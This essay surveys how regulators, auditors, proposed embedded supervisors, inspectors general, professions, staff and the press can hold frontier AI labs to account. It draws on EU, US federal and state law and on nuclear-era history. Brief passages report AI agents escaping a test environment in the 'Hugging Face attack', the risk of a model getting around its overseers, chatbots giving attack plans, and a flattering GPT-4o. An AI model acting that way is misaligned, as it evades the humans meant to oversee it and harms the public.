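Courts usually see a developer's records only after someone sues. Auditors, inspectors and regulators can look earlier and come back regularly, and they often understand the subject better than judges or legislators do. Bovens calls this administrative accountability. By the end of 2026, the law required private labs to answer to some of these bodies, and the labs had promised to give others access.

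| | Must the lab answer? | What the outsider can see | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Documents and the model itself | A fine, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Documents and testimony that it demands | An order to change the company's practices |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | Yes | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | A published report, and a penalty if the attorney general sues |
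| California's verification organisations | No | Whatever the lab agrees to show | A report that a court may consider |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | Whatever the lab agrees to show | Bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | Only by its own promise | Roughly what an employee sees | Bad publicity |

In each case somebody can question a developer about its conduct and form a judgement, which covers most of Bovens's seven elements. The arrangements differ mainly in whether the developer is obliged to answer and whether it could face consequences.

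### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission, the EU's executive body.

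The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

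On paper this meets all seven elements. Most of the large Western developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers against American companies, especially since the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European technology rules. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have little power over a model that a lab keeps for its own use. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, which could easily include a state AGI project.

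### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The FTC can order a company to produce documents and answer questions, and can ask a court to enforce the order. If it concludes that a company has deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, it can make the company stop. It can generally fine a company only for breaking an existing order or a specific rule, so a first offence may cost little.

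The FTC's power to act against deception could make some voluntary promises enforceable, though it has no general authority to decide whether a model is safe to build. If a lab falsely tells the public that it tests every model before its staff use it, the FTC could treat that as deceiving customers. California's attorney general is making a similar argument against OpenAI in court.

### Audits in Illinois and California

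Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids it to make the payment depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

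Suppose that in 2028 an auditor discovers that a lab skipped a safety test promised in its own published framework. The auditor would report this as a material deviation. The lab would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general could sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million if the lab had broken the law before. The auditor could not delay the model's release. Bovens would call the relationship diagonal, because the auditor depends on the attorney general to act.

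The Act has two weaknesses as a means of accountability. First, it lists ten subjects that a lab's framework must cover, but the lab sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. A lab with lax thresholds could pass the audit while taking risks that the auditor thought reckless. Second, even the attorney general receives a redacted copy. The lab may black out trade secrets and anything bearing on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which could include the most important findings.

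Illinois does better on models that a lab uses only internally, which Stix and colleagues thought nobody was governing in 2025. The lab's framework must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The lab must also send the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. The public will not see these summaries, because the Act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests.

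A California law from September 2026 requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer that hired one, the court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

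California's laws mostly hold the auditors to account. The agency can suspend or remove a verification organisation that has a conflict of interest, misrepresents its work or fails to meet professional standards, and each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature. This could help Illinois, whose audits will depend on finding enough competent auditors.

### Promises to the White House and the public

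In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and largely proposes that internal and external auditors assess safety, according to WPXI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and has encouraged the industry to police itself. A company that quietly dropped its external audit would be breaking a promise to Trump, but he might not object because he opposes binding rules.

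The federal government also tests models at a centre inside the Commerce Department. Kornbluh, who campaigns for stricter rules, complains that this testing is voluntary and secret, and that the centre's budget is about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Even a well-funded centre could do little if a company was free to refuse testing.

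Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive promised that month to let them in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. They could see far more than a visiting auditor, including routine decisions that nobody thinks to report.

On a lenient reading, these promises meet Bovens's second element, which can be self-imposed. On a stricter reading they fail, because the evaluator has no right to insist on access. A company could withdraw it when the questions became awkward, which is when access matters most. The promises would be stronger if the companies signed contracts that an evaluator could enforce in court.

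### Evaluators and supervisors

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper on the pace of frontier AI, argues that the labs have promised evaluators when they need supervisors. An evaluator can inspect, warn and perhaps publish, but a supervisor can also stop something. The paper's model is bank supervision, which Anthropic had cited as a precedent. Officials work inside the bank and see its books, but the bank doesn't pay them and can't dismiss them. They can move from questions to warnings to orders, and eventually freeze a product or block a dividend.

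The paper proposes a similar team inside each lab. Participating labs would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. The team would take a concern first to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, who would not report to the chief executive, could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

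This would satisfy the seventh element much better than an evaluator does. It is less clear that it would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began with agents that nobody had decided to let out. According to the paper, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A supervisor could have stopped the tests in May if it had understood the traffic better than the engineers did.

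The paper suggests starting with a contract, but notes that a lab facing a costly stop might withdraw from it or move the work abroad. It says lasting oversight would probably need a law. The independent body does not exist yet. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the proposal, but this does not affect the comparison with banks.

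Bank supervisors also fail. The Swiss regulator warned Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank, which they denied, and she lost her lawsuit. Her secret recordings, which journalists released in 2014, captured examiners who seemed reluctant to confront the bank. A supervisor who works every day among a lab's staff could also become deferential, just as the Dutch agency boards came to side with the managers they oversaw.

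### Private auditors with a public overseer

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private organisations inspect the labs under government-approved standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the third and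 fourth are not yet feasible. Nobody can therefore guarantee that an audit today would detect deliberate deception by a company.

The proposed public overseer for AI auditors resembles the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress set up in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its own standards for auditors.

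| | Who pays? | Who can dismiss them? | Who can halt the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator, as promised | Nobody has announced independent funding | The lab | Nobody outside the lab |
| Illinois auditor | The lab | The lab, by hiring another | Nobody outside the lab |
| Auditor in Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Usually the lab, until somebody finds a better model | The lab, though standard terms would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor | Nobody outside the lab, unless a regulator reads the report and has that power |
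| Supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* | A common fund | An independent body | The supervisor |

The auditing proposal leaves more of the enforcement to others. Customers might avoid a lab with a bad report, insurers might charge it more, and its board might act. These pressures are real, but they work mainly through the company's income, so they have the same limits as owner accountability. Auditing is easier to start, though. A company that would never give an outsider power to stop its work might accept a confidential audit, and auditors would gain the experience that a supervisor would need later. Many of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or campaign for audits, so they would benefit if it were adopted.

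### Who would inspect a government project?

If the US government built AGI in the Department of Energy, the project would have inspectors from the first day. The department's inspector general has auditors and investigators who work inside the department, but its managers do not dictate their findings. Inspectors general have a legal right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from its contractors. They report to the head of the agency and to Congress. For example, if a scientist on the project complained that managers had falsified a safety test, the inspector general could read the original results.

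The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. In November 2026 it reported on a test in which its investigators posed as attackers. According to Kornbluh, four leading chatbots each gave them usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid in under 12 hours. The GAO can do little more with a private lab's products than any customer can, but it could also ask for internal test results if the project belonged to the state.

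Neither body can order an agency to do anything. They recommend, publish, and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, which makes them evaluators under the distinction in *Who Can Say No?*. The GAO has listed the Energy Department's management of its contracts among the government's high-risk areas since 1990, and the department has kept its funding and its contractors. Congress controls the budget, so it could attach much heavier consequences to the same findings if it chose to.

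The Energy Department also has its own security inspectors, who report to the secretary. How much their inspections help depends on how officials act on the findings. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stored the country's weapons-grade uranium. The department's inspector general found that guards had failed to respond properly to alarms and that some cameras had been broken for months. Federal officials at the site had known about maintenance problems, but thought a policy of letting contractors assess themselves left them little room to intervene. If a private lab ran a state AGI project under contract, officials could likewise know about security problems but feel they had little room to intervene.

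### Limits on access, and dismissals

Secrecy limits these forums too. The secretary of defense can stop an audit or investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general if it would expose sensitive operations or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The GAO cannot sue to obtain records of foreign intelligence activities. A president who wanted less scrutiny of a state AGI project could therefore place it in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency instead of the Energy Department.

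Access can also shrink after a forum has begun work. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at nuclear weapons sites. The board can inspect sites and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer publicly but may reject. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that restricted the board's access to buildings, documents and staff. Congress overrode the order the next year. The board kept its access because it had allies in Congress and the department had put the restriction in writing.

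The president can also dismiss the inspectors. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the one at the Energy Department. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. The 30-day rule therefore ensures, at most, that Congress hears about a dismissal.

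Inspectors general who know the president can remove them may avoid the subjects that matter most to the president. How often this happens is hard to measure, because an investigation that nobody opened leaves no record. Only Congress can remove the head of the GAO, its own auditor, so the GAO would probably be more dependable than an inspector general on a project the president cared about personally.

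### *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of a century Congress could also protect the heads of some regulatory agencies from dismissal. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Humphrey's Executor*, that Congress could forbid presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that he could dismiss her, and overruled the 1935 decision.

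Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must be removable by him, because only then are they "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes him. His theory recognises a single chain of accountability, from the official to the president to the voters. Roberts has a point that it is awkward in a democracy when voters cannot remove an independent commissioner. But a single chain works badly when the president is the one who needs checking. In Bovens's terms, the ruling strengthens democratic control by the president and weakens the protection against abuse of power. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them.

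The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably affects dozens of agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In a separate case decided the same day, Federal Reserve governors kept their protection from removal without cause. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency head.

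The FTC's investigation of private labs now depends on commissioners whom the president can dismiss at any time. The investigation may still be rigorous, since it went ahead under Trump, but a company with allies in the White House can appeal to them. Congress would face the same problem if it created an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as some legislators want. Trump dismissed a member of that commission in June 2025.

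Congress can still write rules about how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that would need a vote from the minority party. Such rules can prevent an agency from acting on a president's wishes but cannot make it act, and a safety regulator that does nothing may be the greater danger. Statutes with fixed duties and deadlines, which courts can enforce, would help more.

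The president cannot dismiss state officials, such as the attorney general of Illinois or those who will choose California's verification organisations. Unless Congress overrides the state laws, the public therefore has some forums for holding private labs to account that do not depend on the White House. These forums do not cover a federal project. Illinois's law applies only to nongovernmental developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

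### The regulator that promoted nuclear power

A government that builds AGI could also write its safety rules, and the United States tried this with nuclear energy. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran the weapons programme, had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether those stations were safe.

The two duties came into conflict in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers reported that nobody knew enough to be sure it could run safely at that site. The Commission kept the report from the public and issued the construction permit. Legislators found out, and in 1957 Congress required the advisers to publish their reports on reactor applications. The reactor partly melted in 1966, but caused no serious harm outside the plant.

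In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission separated its regulators from the staff who promoted reactors, but both still answered to the same commissioners. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories questioned its assurances about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing power stations, and the research and weapons work went to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

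Separation did not change attitudes at once, partly because many of the same people stayed on as regulators. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still had some of the old enthusiasm for the industry. Splitting an agency removes the formal conflict of interest, but its staff may need years to start thinking like regulators.

The federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a milder version of the same problem because it belongs to the department responsible for promoting American business. A state AGI project with its own safety office would be closer to the original Commission, since the same officials would both want the system and judge whether it was safe.

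### The weapons sites

The 1974 reform left out the nuclear weapons sites, and the Energy Department went on regulating their safety itself. The department also resisted environmental law for years. In 1984 a federal court rejected the department's argument that its authority over nuclear weapons exempted Y-12 from the hazardous waste law.

In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. The Department of Energy owned the plant and supervised Rockwell, the company that ran it. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals at the company or the department.

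In 1995, a committee of outside experts advised the US Department of Energy to hand over regulation of nuclear safety at its sites to an external body. The department tested the idea with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a few sites, then dropped it. It still regulates most nuclear safety at its own sites, with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board monitoring.

The case for this arrangement is that outsiders would need security clearances and a detailed knowledge of weapons, and that two sets of rules could confuse the staff. The same reasons would apply to a state AGI project, perhaps more strongly, because the few people who understand frontier models well would probably be working on it. But they also applied at Rocky Flats, where outsiders didn't get a proper look inside until an armed raid.

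### Public and private facilities under the same laws

The nuclear cases are dramatic but few, and private companies have caused many disasters too. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) makes a broader comparison, using industries where public bodies and private companies do the same work under the same laws.

Konisky and Teodoro used statistical models to estimate whether ownership by a city, county or other public body, rather than a private owner, predicted a facility's violations and penalties after accounting for other differences between facilities. Their data covered more than 3,000 power plants and more than 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

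| | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking the Clean Air Act | 9 per cent more likely |
| High-priority violations of the Clean Air Act | 20 per cent more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14 per cent more |
| Failures to monitor drinking water properly | 29 per cent more likely |
| A fine after a Clean Air Act violation | 20 per cent less likely |
| Formal enforcement against a water utility after a violation | 3 per cent less likely |

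These are relative differences, so the first figure does not mean that 9 in every 100 public plants broke the law because they were public. Public owners did worse on every measure in the table, though some of the gaps are small, such as the one in formal enforcement against water utilities.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by the incentives on both sides. A private company can raise its prices or attract investors to pay for new equipment, while a city has to persuade voters to accept higher taxes or bills. A city's leaders can also complain to the politicians who oversee the regulator. Regulators have less reason to fine a city because the fine falls on taxpayers, some of whom drink the water, rather than on a company's owners.

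The study does not settle the question for AI. Facilities were not randomly assigned to public or private owners, so an unmeasured difference, such as the age of the equipment, could explain part of the gap. Most of the public owners were local, and their regulators worked for a different level of government. The rules were old and specific. An inspector can measure the lead in drinking water, but nobody has an agreed measure of whether an AI model is under control. Only a handful of frontier labs exist, so a single reckless or careful director could matter more than any average difference between owners.

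Some of these differences suggest that a federal AGI project would be harder to regulate than a city waterworks. The Environmental Protection Agency is independent of the cities it fines, but one federal agency generally cannot sue another, because both answer to the president. It has to negotiate or ask the White House to settle the dispute. A fine would only move money from one federal account to another. To have any effect, a regulator would need the power to halt a training run, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss anyone who used it.

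## Can professional standards or public pressure hold either to account?

Peers and citizens are harder to silence than many official forums, because nobody can dismiss a profession or the public the way a president can dismiss an inspector general. But they often do not know what a developer is doing, and the developer may not have to care what they think.

### How doctors and engineers answer to their peers

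Doctors in Britain cannot practise without a licence from the General Medical Council. The council publishes the standards they must meet, and anyone can complain to it. A tribunal can then question the doctor and, in serious cases, strike them off the register, which bars them from practising in Britain.

The system can reach managers too, if they are doctors. In the early 1990s too many babies died after heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol. In 1998 the council struck off one of the surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, John Roylance, a doctor who had failed to stop the operations.

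American states license engineers, and a licensed engineer must usually approve the plans for a large building personally. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. Nobody faced criminal charges, but Missouri revoked the licenses of two engineers responsible for the design. Their approval of the plans reduced the problem of many hands by making it easier to establish who was responsible.

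These arrangements meet all seven of Bovens's elements, but they can be slow. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist in Bristol, raised the alarm for years before the council acted. By then he had moved to Australia because he struggled to find another post in Britain. The arrangements also have gaps. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the people who design cars usually need no licence.

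| | Doctors | Engineers who approve buildings | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Licence | Required | Required | None |
| Tribunal that can end a career | Yes | Yes, the state licensing board | None |

The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it. But nobody has to be a member to train an AI model, so expulsion would have little effect on a researcher. The American body that sets engineering exams offered one in software engineering, but only 81 people took it in its first five years, and the body dropped it in 2019.

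Licensing could help with AI as it does with buildings. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve every large training run, managers would find it harder to overrule that engineer, because giving in could end the engineer's career. But a tribunal needs an agreed standard of good practice. Missouri's authorities could compare the walkways with the building code, and nothing comparable exists for controlling very advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence do what people intend. A tribunal would also have to recruit from a small field in which many experts work for the labs or own shares in them. A narrower code could still cover conduct that almost all researchers would condemn, such as falsifying a safety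 test.

### Publication and safety teams

Scientists normally answer to each other by publishing their methods, so others can repeat and criticise the work. AI labs publish a lot, but they choose what to leave out. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

A company can also pressure researchers it employs. In 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She objected and lost her job. Google said she had resigned, while she said she was fired. The paper came out the next year, and many researchers have cited it. Gebru's peers could judge her argument, but they had no power over how Google treated her.

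Most labs also have internal safety teams, which have professional accountability in Romzek and Dubnick's sense only as long as managers choose to defer to them. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on control of superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

Two years later, a panel of experts found that such teams still lacked final authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

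### Protests and resignations

AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of skilled people, which gives staff some power over their employers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

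In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter urging limits on military AI. They accused officials of trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. By then the main American labs had abandoned their bans on military work. Staff can evidently change a company's decision, but they struggle to make the change last when competitors take the work instead.

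Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly, and that many of the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no financial interest in the company's valuation.

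Hubinger, who stayed, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what staff believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but said the risk from present models was low.

Coxon had little to say about misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what competition would do later. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his objection that the final race to superintelligence should not begin from "a private company's Slack". A professional tribunal would have had no case to hear, because Coxon was objecting to what the industry was trying to do. Wiblin thinks that Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face hack did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. Wiblin wants such action himself, but his impression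 fits the limited role that a resignation can play. Someone who resigns can inform a forum that has power, but then loses access to further information.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and urged the industry to change course. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Because Wang's warning was about the whole industry, it committed him to very little.

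### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest collective statement by AI staff, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It warned that AI that automates AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

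By the end of the first day 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi says he thinks this was deliberate, since people who disagree about the present danger could all support getting ready.

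OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly to the employees' call for a slowdown, while Meta and Google said little. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the call, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

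A petition does not hold an employer to account if the employer helped to write it. The signers did not accuse any company or ask any to explain itself, and a chief executive who signed was partly asking the government to restrain him. They argued that each company is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. If they are right, even good professional standards inside a single lab would not solve the problem, because a lab that followed them would fall behind. The signers therefore asked the government to create something with power over all the labs, but four months later it had not done so.

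### Scientists inside the Manhattan Project

Coxon explained his resignation to millions of people. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. He had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project had trouble reaching even their own government. On 1 June 1945 a committee advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, replied within days. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other countries unwilling to trust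 American proposals to control nuclear weapons. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They felt obliged to speak because they knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

The report was secret, and showing it to an unauthorised person would have been a crime under the Espionage Act, so the group could not ask other physicists, journalists or most legislators for support. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, and one of Stimson's aides told him falsely that the secretary was out of town. Franck gave it to an assistant instead, with a covering note in which Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, criticised the report for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The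 Franck Report* (2017). On 16 June a panel of four scientists, including Compton, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly.

Physicists therefore disagreed, and the government chose which of them to listen to. Another of the seven, Leo Szilard, then organised a petition that opposed using the bomb until Japan had been given a chance to surrender on published terms. The museum counts 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at the project's plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, remembered "a kind of soundproof wall" around the scientists.

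Bovens would probably call all this consultation, because the government had not yet acted. But the scientists had no way to get an explanation afterwards either. The government allowed Rabinowitch to publish the report in 1946 only in censored form. A military censor had blotted out one whole sentence and changed a warning not to leave the decision "to military tacticians alone".

### The campaign over the 1946 Act

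The scientists had far more influence once the public knew about the bomb. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published an official account of the project, which showed the scientists what they could safely discuss. In October 1945 Congress received a bill, drafted in the War Department, that would have let serving officers hold the top posts in a new atomic energy agency and imposed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. The House committee handling the bill planned to finish with it after one day of hearings.

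Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose the bill. They opened an office in Washington, explained nuclear physics to legislators and reporters, and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The committee held another day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival version with the scientists' help, and the resulting Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge of atomic energy.

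The scientists had changed who ran the programme, which was a real achievement, but they had not made it much more open. The Act still made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, with penalties up to death for passing it on with intent to harm the country. The scientists also wanted international control of nuclear weapons, but negotiations at the United Nations failed.

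The government also controlled nuclear scientists' careers. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a rapid effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, after charges that covered both his past links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and he could no longer advise on nuclear weapons. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, calling the process flawed. A tribunal could therefore end a nuclear scientist's career in the field, but it belonged to the government and judged a scientist who had disagreed with official policy. A state AGI project would need similar clearances, and its director could be tempted to use them against scientists who disagree.

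### Legal protection for staff who speak out

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anybody except the companies, according to The Hill. California's SB 53 now protects some employees, chiefly those whose work involves managing the most serious risks, but the Future of Life Institute still criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee to disparage it. Wiblin thinks protection for AI whistleblowers might win enough votes in Congress to survive a veto. Staff on a classified project could legally take a concern to an inspector general and, if it was urgent, to the congressional intelligence committees. But the president can dismiss the inspector general, and courts seldom review a decision to withdraw a security clearance. Anyone who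 went to the press with classified information could go to prison, because the Espionage Act makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. An employee of a private lab who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks a lawsuit and losing money.

### Customers and the press

Customers can change a company's product quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days because users complained that it flattered them too much. That August it replaced GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users almost at once when many of them protested. OpenAI had no duty to explain itself in either case, but it stood to lose subscribers. Some users were attached to GPT-4o partly because of its warmth, which was close to what critics thought was wrong with it.

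A state AGI project might have no customers except other parts of the government. Citizens who disliked it would have to keep paying for it through their taxes.

Journalists are a more definite forum because they ask specific questions and publish a judgement. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been threatening to take shares from departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. Within a week Altman apologised and the company began releasing people from the promise. OpenAI could have refused to comment, but it gave way because the story embarrassed it in front of staff it needed to keep.

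The story depended on former employees who were willing to show documents to a reporter. During the Manhattan Project, the government asked American editors not to mention atomic research, and nearly all of them complied. In 1945 General Groves recruited a *New York Times* reporter, William Laurence, who became the only journalist with real access and wrote many of the project's press releases. Newspapers are less deferential now, and in 1971 the Supreme Court allowed two of them to publish a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. But a newspaper can question a secret project only after someone has taken a serious legal risk to reveal that the project exists.

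### Scorecards by campaign groups

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Over 50,000 people have signed its call for a ban until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that development can be done safely, according to the Center for AI Safety. The institute also publishes a scorecard twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

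| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for governance and accountability, summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | Yes |
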